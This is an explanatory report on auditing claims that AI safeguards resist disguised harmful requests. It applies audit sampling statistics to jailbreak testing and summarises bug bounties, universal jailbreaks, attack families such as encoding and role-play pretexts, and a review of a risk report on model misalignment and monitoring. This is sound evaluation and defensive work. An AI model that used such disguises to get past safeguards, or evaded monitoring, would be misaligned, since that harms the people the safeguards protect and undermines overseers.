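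In the United States, auditors of listed companies can carry that expectation from one year to the next. Their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), calls this benchmarking. Under its *AS 2201*, the auditor tests an automated control once to set a baseline. In later years the auditor can skip that test after confirming that nobody has changed the control and that the company still has effective controls over who can alter its programs and how it runs its computers. The auditor must eventually set a new baseline, after a time that depends on the circumstances. AUASB instead requires a new test at least every third audit, and in every audit if the control deals with a significant risk.

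If an administrator at Marlow closes the accounts by hand, one timely closure is weak evidence about the next. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12* called for auditors who rely on manual controls to test how consistently staff apply them, which usually means taking a sample. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) explains how to do this, drawing on the American standard AU-C 330. The auditor decides what counts as a deviation (for example, an invoice that no authorised person approved), checks that the list of items is complete, draws some at random, and counts the deviations. If the auditor can tolerate a deviation rate of up to 5%, a sample of 45 items is enough when it contains no deviations. Allowing for one deviation requires 78 items, and allowing for two requires 105.

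These documents cover financial audits. SOC 2 examiners follow separate standards, but they also choose between testing a mechanism once and sampling a person's work many times.

Even with ordinary software, one test may not be enough. *The Trials and Tribulations of Automated Application Controls* (Vazzana, 2017) describes a program that compares invoices over $50 with orders and delivery records. Someone with access to the settings could raise the limit to $50,000 for a few weeks, and an auditor who tested the program at any other time would miss the change. Vazzana, a partner at the accounting firm BDO, also advises auditors to test each path through a program separately, especially those where it should refuse a transaction.

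### The arithmetic of a clean sample

GAO's figure of 45 comes from a short calculation. If *p* is the true failure rate and *n* is the number of items in a random sample, the chance of finding no failures is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a control fails 5% of the time, a sample of 45 would have no failures about 10% of the time (0.95^45 ≈ 0.10). An auditor who finds none can therefore be 90% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. GAO generally accepts 90% because auditors have other evidence about the same controls, such as interviews and direct checks of the accounts.

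The same formula gives the upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the result. At 95% confidence, it is the rate at which a sample with no failures would occur only 5% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 25 items, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11%. (The approximation 3/*n* gives 12%.) If an auditor checked 25 of Marlow's leavers and found every account closed on time, Marlow might still be closing accounts late for one leaver in nine. The hospital could perhaps accept that, since most late closures do no harm. It should worry much more if the 25 items were harmful requests used to test Marlow's filter, because an attacker can keep trying.

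If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent (the result of one does not change the odds of another), the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At a failure rate of 0.1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. The table combines the two formulas. Each row assumes that the safeguards blocked every attempt in the test and that the true failure rate equals the upper bound.

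| Attempts in the test, all blocked | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Attacker's chance in 100 attempts | Attacker's chance in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 45 | 6.4% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 28,434 | 0.011% | 1% | 10% |

To show that someone who makes 1,000 attempts has no more than a 10% chance of getting past a control, a tester would need to make more than 28,000 attempts without the control failing once. That is far more than the samples of 25 or 45 that an auditor may be used to.

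### Why real attempts are not independent

The attacker's columns in that table are a rough guide, and the real chances could be much higher or lower. Suppose one disguise in 1,000 always gets past Marlow's safeguards and the other 999 never do. The average failure rate is 0.1%. An attacker who picks one disguise at random and tries it 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of success, because repeating a disguise always gives the same result. An attacker who picks again at random before each of 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After finding the disguise that works, that attacker can reuse it to succeed every time, and so can anyone they tell.

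Adaptive attackers, who change their method after seeing how a safeguard responds, succeed more often than attackers who choose methods at random, because they learn from each refusal. Marlow can reduce their chances by suspending accounts that send many harmful requests.

The same problem affects how much a test proves. The restated version of Marlow's behaviour claim involved 1,000 harmful requests, each tried five times in each of ten disguises, for a total of 50,000 attempts. As evidence about other disguises, these attempts are closer to a sample of ten. Even if the ten were chosen at random from all possible disguises and none ever worked, the upper bound on the share of disguises that work would be 26%.

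### What a language model changes

The most obvious difference between a model and an ordinary program is that a model's output can vary by chance. Testing an automated control once is enough only if the same input always produces the same output, and Atil and colleagues found that hosted models can give different answers to the same input even at temperature zero. A single test can also be inadequate for safeguards that involve no chance. A filter that searches for banned words treats the same message identically every time, but testing it on one message tells an auditor almost nothing about how it treats messages that nobody has sent yet.

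The range of inputs is a harder problem than randomness. Marlow can give the auditor a complete list of the people who left last year, but nobody can list every message people might send to a model. A random sample of Marlow's logs would give the auditor a good estimate for ordinary use in that period, but attacks may be rare in the logs, and next month's attacks may look quite different.

Failures also tend to cluster in unusual inputs, where a random sample is likely to miss them. Suppose Marlow's filter misses half of the harmful requests in one language and catches all of those in other languages. If one harmful request in 1,000 is in that language, the filter's overall failure rate is 0.05%. A random sample of 45 harmful requests has about a 96% chance of containing none in that language, yet anyone who writes harmful requests in it will get past the filter half the time. Vazzana's advice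 to test every path works when a programmer can list the paths, but nobody has such a list for a model.

Benchmarking is also difficult because it depends on stability. The PCAOB considers it less suitable for programs that change often, and warns that an automated control may depend on data outside the program, as an interest calculation depends on a table of rates. A model's answers depend on its weights, standing instructions and settings, and providers change all of these.

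The PCAOB also gives an example of a control that fails without being changed. Its designers assumed that a file would contain only positive amounts, and the control stops working when negative amounts appear. Marlow's filter could fail similarly if its designers expected plain text and users began sending encoded messages.

Finally, auditors' sampling methods work best for unintentional errors. GAO lists changes in key staff, seasonal peaks in work and human error as causes of deviations. An administrator who forgets to close an account hasn't picked the one that would do the most damage. Auditors do plan for fraud, and AUASB suggests unannounced tests where the risk is high. But a random sample gives an average failure rate, and an attacker can choose the inputs on which the safeguards are weakest.

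### What auditors can still check in the usual way

Defenders of standard audits can accept all this and still argue that most of Marlow's controls are ordinary computing. They are right about nearly all of the infrastructure claim. The consistency assumption suits encryption settings and the program that writes the access log, provided the auditor also checks who can switch them off.

The usual methods also suit much of the conduct claim. If Marlow released 14 models last year, the auditor can look for a safety review of each one dated before its release. GAO notes that auditors may need to test every instance of a control that operates only once or twice a year, and checking all 14 releases would not take much longer. The auditor doesn't need the upper bound formula in that case, because nothing is left outside the sample, but must still confirm that the list of releases is complete.

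Auditors can even apply fixed tests to the safeguards. They can check that someone approved each change to the filter, and compare the number of requests Marlow's servers handled with the number of decisions the filter recorded. If the servers handled 2,000,000 requests and the filter recorded 1,998,000 decisions, 2,000 requests may have bypassed it. Software can make this comparison for every request in a year instead of a sample. The comparison could reveal a new product that engineers had forgotten to connect to the filter, which an outside attack test on the main product would miss.

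There are exceptions here too. A signature on a safety review doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the results. GAO cautions that documents generally don't show how effectively staff applied a control, so auditors should also watch or question the staff, and may repeat the work themselves. Some infrastructure controls also contain models. If Marlow used a model to spot employees opening prompts for suspicious reasons, the auditor would need to know how many suspicious cases it missed.

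### A filter that runs and a filter that works

It is a serious mistake to treat proof that a filter was running as proof that it stops harmful requests, and auditors' vocabulary makes this mistake easy. GAO distinguishes a control that a company has put into use from one that is "operating effectively", which sounds like the assurance a customer such as a hospital wants. But auditors judge effectiveness by counting deviations, which GAO defines as cases in which someone did not follow the control.

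An auditor testing the control "a filter screens every customer request" would count a request as a deviation if it skipped the filter. If the filter screened all 2,000,000 requests but let through 300 of the 1,000 disguised harmful ones, the auditor would count no deviations, even though attackers got past the filter 30% of the time.

Under the PCAOB's auditing standards, a control has a deficiency in design if it would miss its objective even when it operated exactly as intended. An auditor who knew about the 300 requests could therefore object, at least if the control's stated objective was to stop harmful requests rather than just screen them.

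An auditor may be able to judge the design of a simple rule by reading it. For example, a rule that accounts must be closed within three days of an employee leaving will not stop someone who logs in on the first evening. But nobody can tell which disguised attacks will get past a filter built from a language model by reading the numbers inside it. The auditor has to see how the filter responds to attacks, so judging its design takes the kind of repeated testing that auditors normally use only to check how a control operates.

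Marlow's lack of reported incidents does not show that its controls work. The PCAOB does not let auditors infer that a control works from finding no errors in the accounts. This caution is even more necessary with AI models, because someone who obtains forbidden help from a model has no reason to report it.

### One control, rewritten

Suppose Marlow's SOC 2 report lists this control: "A filter screens every customer request for harmful content, and the security team reviews the filter's settings each quarter." The table shows a statistical version of this control, with invented figures.

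| Part | Statistical version |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4 of the model and version 7 of the filter, with the settings customers get |
| Population of inputs | Every combination of 2,000 harmful requests and ten families of disguise, on a list that an outside tester keeps private |
| Sample | The tester draws 100 combinations at random from each family and sends each one once, in a new conversation |
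| Failure | Two graders agree that the answer gives forbidden help, even in part |
| Threshold and confidence | At 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of attempts succeed overall and fewer than 5% in any family |
| Pass mark | No more than four failures in the 1,000 attempts, and no more than one in any family |
| Retest trigger | A change to the model, the filter or their settings; a report of a new family of disguise; otherwise every three months |
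| Action on failure | Within 24 hours, Marlow tells customers and returns to the last version that passed; the tester then draws a new sample for any repaired version |

When a sample contains failures, the upper bound is the failure rate at which that many failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. The bound is about 0.9% for four failures in 1,000 and just over 1% for five, so the pass mark is four. The separate limit for each family deals with clustering. If all four failures were in the same family, Marlow would meet the overall limit but still fail the test, because one disguise was working too often.

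Random selection is essential because it gives each draw the same chance of landing on a weak spot, so the tester can use the formula even if failures cluster. The result then applies to the 20,000 combinations on the tester's list, but not to an eleventh family of disguise. Covering that family would require changing the design of the test, because a larger sample from the same list would still leave it out.

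A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would fail the test more than half the time because the sample is small. Marlow might complain that this is too strict. With 10,000 attempts and a pass mark calculated in the same way, that model would almost certainly meet the overall limit, so Marlow could pay for a larger test if it were confident in its safeguards.

Marlow should not be able to repeat the small test until the model passes, so its assurer should report every run. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 3% chance of meeting the overall limit in one test, but a 44% chance of meeting it at least once in 20. GAO tells auditors not to extend a sample with too many deviations and then judge it by the standard tables, which guards against a similar problem.

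A threshold of 1% per attempt is also weak protection against a persistent attacker, who would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Marlow could reduce the chance to about 5% per account by adding a fixed control that suspends any account after five blocked requests, and an auditor could test that rule in the ordinary way. The attacker could open more accounts, so Marlow would also need to check customers' identities. Estimating the risk requires evidence about both the filter and the accounts, and neither the tester nor the accountant would normally collect all of it.

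### Three frameworks that go part of the way

Three groups published guidance in 2026 that moves beyond fixed controls. COSO, the committee behind the framework that companies most often use to evaluate their financial reporting controls, issued guidance on generative AI in February. The guidance asks companies to list their uses of AI, assess the risks, design and introduce controls, and monitor the results, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. Deloitte believes auditors and managers must move from checks at a single point in time to continuous monitoring because generative AI's outputs vary.

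Deloitte also recommends logging model versions and prompts, controlling changes to prompts and settings, and investigating whether a failure came from the prompt, the data the system retrieved or a supplier's change. These measures would support the system description, the retest trigger and the action on failure in Marlow's rewritten control, but they do not supply a pass mark. One of the suggested indicators, the percentage of outputs that people override, works well in an accounts department, where an employee who sees a wrong figure will correct it. It wouldn't reveal successful attacks on Marlow's model, because an attacker who gets the output they wanted has no reason to override it.

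The June framework from FEI, the finance executives' association, comes closer to a statistical control because it includes tests against known correct results. Marlow could run such a test with harmful requests that its model should refuse. The company would still have to choose a threshold and a confidence level, and keep its developers from preparing for the test set.

FEI also suggests comparing the main system with an independent "challenger" model. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.01% of attacks will get past both. If they tend to miss the same kinds of attack, perhaps because their makers trained them on similar examples, nearly 1% could still get past both. The framework also includes data analysis to detect unusual patterns. The human review it relies on is practical for a company's accounts, but no staff could read every answer Marlow's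 model gives before a customer sees it.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, most directly addresses the gap between whether a control is running and whether it works. It argues that an assurer should examine both how people build and run an AI system and the outcomes the system produces. Its framework sets out who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life, and provides interview questions for those people, a rubric for rating the process and its outcomes against good practice, and a report template. The paper treats process and outcomes as complementary but incomplete evidence, and does not try to show that a better process causes better results.

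An assurer who applied this idea to Marlow could report separately that the filter screened every request from January to June and that four of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded in a June test. Separate conclusions would prevent a perfect result for screening from hiding a poor result for stopping attacks.

The evidence for the framework is still limited. Kim and colleagues applied it themselves to a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. This gives some reason to think assurers could use the framework to find real problems, but both tools probably face far fewer attackers than a model on public sale. Their definition of a third party is also looser than ISO/IEC's, because it requires only that assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Another department at Marlow could qualify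 under this definition, and the hospital would again depend on Marlow to choose the attacks and the pass mark.

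## How to test a claim that a model resists disguised inputs

An outside tester could choose the attacks and the pass mark instead of Marlow. However, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. Government officials faced this problem in 2026, when Anthropic released its Fable model to the public and they feared that users could get around its safeguards. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how they improvised and raised their concerns informally. A tester therefore has to design most of the test, starting with the wording of the claim.

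### From a slogan to a testable claim

To make the claim "Our safeguards block harmful requests, even disguised ones" testable, Marlow first has to specify which harms it covers. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, a tester describes looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. One model took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but about ten minutes on other harmful ones. Testing only the biological requests would have made that model look about 30 times harder to attack than testing only the others.

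Marlow also has to specify the disguises. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, sort attacks by how the input works on the model, whatever harm the attacker is after. They did this for MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems. Their classification has four branches:

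- **Perturbation:** the attacker changes the spelling or wording but keeps the meaning.
- **Encoding abuse:** the attacker represents the text in another form.
- **Overt carriers:** the attacker uses ordinary language but adds a pretext, such as a role for the model to play.
- **Composition and ordering:** the attacker splits up or rearranges the request within one message.

Each branch contains narrower families, and every attack belongs to exactly one family. This classification helps a tester choose a balanced set of attacks, because well-known tricks such as role play tend to dominate informal collections. Marlow would need to say whether "disguised" includes overt carriers, which often leave the request unconcealed and supply a pretext for answering it.

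Maple and colleagues exclude conversations of several messages, attacks that use other languages, and instructions planted in documents or tool results. The hospital's assistant reads letters from strangers, so the hospital would want planted instructions in the test. Conversations also belong in the test. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared single-message attacks with longer conversations on the same models and found that success rates differed by up to 55 percentage points. Neither kind of attack was always more successful.

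The tester must also record exactly which system they attacked. A provider may sell the same model with different safeguards to different customers, so GovAI's report recommends a separate result for each major way of offering it. SecureBio asks developers for a version as close as possible to the one they will release, with the same tools, settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters.

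Finally, someone has to define a successful attack and decide what success rate is tolerable. The UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends that developers state which attackers they are considering and what they assume about them. A success rate of 1% might be acceptable for insults, but not for help with a weapon, where one success could be enough to cause serious harm. In this example, Marlow claims that fewer than 1% of disguised requests obtain any forbidden help.

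### Plain requests, then disguised ones

The tester first sends harmful requests undisguised. If the model answers many of them, it is weak even without disguises. The tester then disguises the same requests and sends each one in a new conversation. Because the requests are the same, any fall in the share blocked should come from the disguises.

MLCommons used this design for its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark. Version 0.5, from October 2025, is the latest with published scores. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) sent 39 language models 1,200 plain requests covering 12 kinds of harm, then applied publicly known attack tactics to every request. Under attack, the average share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, and all 39 models did worse. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that 35 of them dropped at least one grade on a five-step scale from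 Poor to Excellent, and that none scored better than Good.

This is good evidence that well-known attacks still work on many models. It is weaker evidence of how well any one model would resist real attackers, because the average depends heavily on which tactics are tested. A few tactics accounted for much of the attacks' success, and the weakest had almost no effect. Suppose one tactic succeeds 60% of the time and nine others never do. The average is 6%, and adding ten more useless tactics would halve it to 3% without making the model any safer. The hospital should therefore ask for a separate result for each family of tactics.

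It could not look up Marlow in the benchmark either. MLCommons tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and withheld their names.

### Whether the model can read the disguise

A model that can't understand a disguised request won't give a harmful answer to it. The tester might then credit the safeguards when the model was only confused. Goel and colleagues suggest confusion as one reason a model might score better under attack than on plain requests.

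To check for this, the tester puts harmless questions with known answers into the same disguise. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this with difficult four-option science questions for two attacks of a kind that had got past Anthropic's earlier filters. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% without a disguise, 49% under the first attack and 32.3% under the second. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about 15% under the second.

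Suppose Marlow's model correctly answers 28 of 30 harmless questions in plain text but only 4 of 30 in one disguise. If it also answers none of 30 harmful requests in that disguise, this is very weak evidence that its safeguards work, because it may not have understood the requests. Marlow's next model might read the disguise easily and answer. The tester should report results for this family of disguises separately and leave them out of the main result.

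Filters that act before the model are an exception. If Marlow's logs show that the input filter stopped a request, the block counts as real whether or not the model would have understood the request.

### Disguises the provider has not seen

Marlow can train its filters on any published disguise. The tester should therefore include families of disguises that Marlow has not seen and report the results for those families separately. AIUC's customers would benefit from separate results on new attacks for the same reason.

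Anthropic ran a test of this kind on its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with these filters refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data, compared with 14% without the filters. The improvement is large, but Anthropic both built the filters and chose the attacks.

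An outside body could hold the test data instead. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST launched a programme to test AI models on blind data, which their developers have never seen. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) explains that researchers contribute unpublished datasets and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes each score with a measure of its uncertainty.

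NIST's programme does not yet test resistance to misuse. It started with three tests and results from one model. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* lists the subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety video. NIST warns against using the early results to predict general performance. Still, the arrangement would suit a private collection of disguised inputs, if someone contributed one.

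The disguises are hard to keep secret after the first test. A tester who uses Marlow's ordinary service leaves every disguise in Marlow's logs, and Marlow could train on them before the next round. The two sides could agree that Marlow won't train on the disguises, or they could use a secure enclave so that Marlow can't see the requests.

### An attacker who learns

Defences that passed fixed tests have often failed against attackers who could adapt to them. The tester therefore also needs adaptive attackers, whether people or software. The hospital learns very little if nobody breaks the safeguards in an afternoon, so the report should state how long the attackers had, how many requests they sent, how skilled they were and what they knew about the safeguards. It should also state whether Marlow suspended their accounts as it would a customer's.

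Anthropic has published detailed results from this kind of testing. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of the Constitutional Classifiers through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on the great majority of forbidden questions in a subject. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

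No participant got all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and none got more than six answered in similar detail to an unguarded model. But participants did extract some harmful information. If "any forbidden help" had counted as success, as it does in Marlow's claim, the same bounty would have shown that the safeguards could fail.

The bounty also exposed a programming error outside the filters, which let participants receive a little more text after the output filter had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the error. A tester who examined only the filter would have missed it, so the test should cover the whole system that customers use.

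That early version refused many more ordinary requests than later versions did. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a more practical version for a week. Four participants passed all eight levels of the challenge, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the filters' successors. Red-teamers attacked several designs, this time with eight forbidden questions. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

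| Design | Requests sent | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One filter that reads the answer together with the input | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The last column is not an attack success rate, because red-teamers may send thousands of requests while they develop one method. The counts are also small. If the designs in the first two rows were equally strong, the newer one would do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time.

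The bounty for the third design produced no universal jailbreak that elicited answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. But experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The test result therefore depended on who attacked the design.

Anthropic then built a final version, which red-teamers attacked for more than 1,700 hours. None got it to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. This is strong evidence that the final version resists attackers with similar skills and time, but weaker evidence that it resists better-equipped ones. In February 2026, the month after the paper appeared, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

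When attackers are persistent, the effort they need to succeed is often a more useful measure than their success rate. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A buyer can compare these costs with what an attacker might be willing to spend.

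### Harmless requests in disguise

Marlow could pass every test described so far by blocking anything that looks odd. This would be a nuisance for the hospital, because its letters contain abbreviations, drug codes, scanning errors and passages in other languages. The tester should therefore also send harmless requests in the same disguises and count how many the safeguards block. GovAI's report recommends that companies publish the rate at which they block harmless requests.

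Anthropic's 2025 filters increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, while the final 2026 version flagged 0.05% of traffic. If the hospital sent 10,000 letters a month, it could expect about 38 extra refusals at the first rate and about five flagged letters at the second. The real numbers could be higher, because medical letters may look more like disguised requests than ordinary conversation does, so the hospital should ask for a test on letters similar to its own.

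### Checking the graders

Testers have to decide whether each answer gave forbidden help. Two people can read 300 answers, but for tens of thousands, testers usually rely on another language model, which also makes mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared five possible graders on 921 items whose correct labels they knew. The grader they chose marked 17.1% of the harmful answers as safe and 29.7% of the safe ones as harmful. One they rejected marked 84.8% of the harmful answers as safe.

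Grading errors this large can hide a low failure rate. If Marlow's model gave no forbidden help in 300 attempts, a grader that wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe answers would report about 89 successful attacks. If a grader instead misses 17.1% of successful attacks, a calculated upper bound of 1% on the attack success rate should be about 1.2%.

The grader was probably more accurate on plain requests than on disguised ones. By the benchmark's own figures, it marked about 20% of answers to plain requests as harmful, and that share would have been at least 29.7% if it had wrongly flagged 29.7% of the safe answers among them. Some of the 20-point fall in safe answers may therefore come from the grader and not from the models.

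MLCommons seems to have recognised this kind of problem. In announcing the February methodology, MLCommons (2026) stresses that this is not a benchmark release. Maple and colleagues say they held back scores mainly because nobody had measured the graders' reliability separately for each kind of attack. An overall accuracy figure could hide a grader's inability to judge answers to one kind.

Marlow's tester should have people label a random sample of answers from every family without seeing the automated grader's decision. People should also read every answer the grader marks as a success. Goel and colleagues suggest using a grader from a different provider from the model under test, so the two are less likely to share blind spots.

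### What 300 blocked attempts are worth

Suppose the tester draws ten families at random from a large private catalogue, confirms that Marlow's model can read them, and sends 30 harmful requests in each. The safeguards block all 300. If the attempts were independent, the formula for a clean sample would give an upper confidence bound of about 1%.

But attempts in the same family tend to succeed or fail together. The intra-family correlation measures this tendency, and is 0 if their results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If the correlation is 0.2 and 5% of all attempts succeed, then after one success, another attempt in that family has a 24% chance of succeeding.

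If *n* is the total number of attempts, *m* the number in each family and *ρ* the correlation, the attempts carry roughly the weight of this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

For Marlow, this is 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) = 300 / 6.8, or about 44. The upper bound becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/44), or about 6.6%.

The rate could be that high even after 300 blocks. For example, if 26% of the families in the catalogue are weak and a quarter of attempts in each weak family succeed, the overall success rate is about 6.5%. A random draw of ten families would miss all the weak ones about 5% of the time, and the tester would then see no successes.

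The formula is approximate. If the families ranged gradually from strong to weak instead of falling into two groups, the same correlation could give a bound of about 3.3%. The tester also has to assume a value for the correlation, because a test without successes can't show how successes cluster. An earlier version of the model that failed more often might provide an estimate. UK AISI has published a statistical method called HiBayES for results grouped in this way.

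Sending more requests in the same ten families would help very little. Even a million in each would count as only about 50 independent attempts, for a bound of 5.8%. Spreading the original 300 attempts over 100 families, three in each, would count as about 214 independent attempts and lower the bound to 1.4%. The tester should spend any extra money on more families.

The right bound also depends on what the reader wants to know.

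| What the reader asks about | Upper bound after 300 blocks |
|---|---|
| The average over the ten families tested | About 1% |
| One particular family among the ten | About 9.5%, from its 30 attempts |
| The average over the whole catalogue | About 6.6%, if the correlation is 0.2 |
| Families outside the catalogue | None |

The 1% figure applies only to those ten families, with requests drawn at random from the tester's list, so it needs no correction for clustering. A tester who treats the ten families as a sample of the catalogue would have to correct for it.

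The bounds don't apply to families of disguises outside the catalogue, because the random draw could not have included them. New disguises may also work better than known ones, because Marlow has had time to prepare for the known ones. The adaptive attackers can provide some evidence about new disguises, but only about how much effort it took them to find one.

### The scope statement and the conclusion

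The test is one part of a longer process. AISI recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and then justify why this is sufficient. It wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or review it. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that uses such evidence to support a decision about deployment.

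Readers can judge the argument only if they know how the tester obtained the results. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard, developed with 23 experts, for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A report on safeguards needs similar information about what the tester measured and how. Goel and colleagues also want auditors to have a log of every request and answer, with times, model versions and attack settings, and digital fingerprints that would reveal later changes.

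A scope statement for Marlow might look like this, with invented results:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1% of disguised harmful requests obtain forbidden help, averaged over the families tested |
| System | Version 4 of the model with version 7 of the filter, as customers of the main service receive them |
| Dates | 1 to 12 June |
| Harms | Help with weapons, cyberattacks and fraud; requests drawn at random from a private list of 2,000 |
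| Disguises | Ten families drawn at random from a private catalogue, in single English messages |
| Excluded after checking | An eleventh family, in which the model answered only four of 30 harmless questions correctly |
| Success | Two people agree that the answer gives forbidden help, even in part |
| Plain requests | No successes in 300 attempts |
| Disguised requests | No successes in 300 attempts |
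| Adaptive attack | Two specialists had 80 hours and 20,000 requests, without account suspensions; after 31 hours they found a disguise that worked for 12 of 20 harmful requests |
| Wrongful blocking | The safeguards blocked 14 of 400 harmless disguised requests (3.5%) |
| Not tested | Longer conversations, other languages, images, instructions planted in documents, and the trial product |

The conclusion could then read:

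"In our opinion, between 1 and 12 June, version 4 of Marlow's model with version 7 of its filter would have given forbidden help for fewer than 1% of harmful requests from our list, averaged over the ten families of disguise we tested. The 1% figure is an upper bound at 95% confidence, based on 300 attempts. After 31 hours, two specialists who could adapt their methods found another disguise that worked. We give no opinion on other disguises, longer conversations, other languages or later versions."

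The specialists' success is consistent with the 1% figure, because their disguise was not among the ten families, but it refutes the literal meaning of Marlow's original slogan. The assurer should report the specialists' success in the conclusion, since many readers will read nothing else.

Marlow's marketing department will probably want a shorter version, which should not suggest that the safeguards are unbreakable. MLCommons reports that a draft update to ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terms, says jailbreaks "cannot be completely prevented". Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. The words in bold below would overstate Marlow's result.

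| Tempting wording | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "Our safeguards **block** disguised requests" | The specialists found a disguise that worked |
| "**99% effective** against jailbreaks" | The figure applies to ten families, not to jailbreaks in general |
| "Tested against **all known** attacks" | The tester used ten families from one catalogue and left out several kinds of attack |
| "Fewer than 1% of **attackers** succeed" | The test counted attempts, and one attacker can make thousands |
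| "Our **models** passed" | The tester examined one version of one model with one version of its filter |
| "Independently verified as **safe**" | The tester measured resistance to certain requests and did not judge whether the product was safe |

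## What outside reviewers were allowed to see and what they found

Marlow's scope statement assumes that the tester chose the attacks, had enough time and could publish whatever the hospital needed to know. At least one of these assumptions was often false for the outside reviewers who examined Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026. Their reviews also show what reviewers can learn with more access, particularly where Anthropic let them read a fuller version of a document than it published.

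### The internal version of a risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document published in August, assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models as they stood on 15 July. It rates the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, as low. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its precautions would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

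In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted Anthropic's risk rating but not all of the argument for it. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss that the main reason for agreeing weakens as models become more capable.

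Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas even an AAL-1 auditor would also test a system. Still, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version changed one of their findings, leading them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. No outside expert could have learned this from the public report. The reviewers learned it from the fuller document alone, without working in Anthropic's offices or using its internal tools.

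Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. The reviewers report that it redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions. A veto can still distort what the public sees. If Marlow commissioned four reviews and vetoed the one that went badly, the hospital would find three favourable reviews and have no reason to suspect a fourth. Anthropic allowed a fairly harsh review to appear, which is modest evidence that it did not use its veto to hide criticism in this case.

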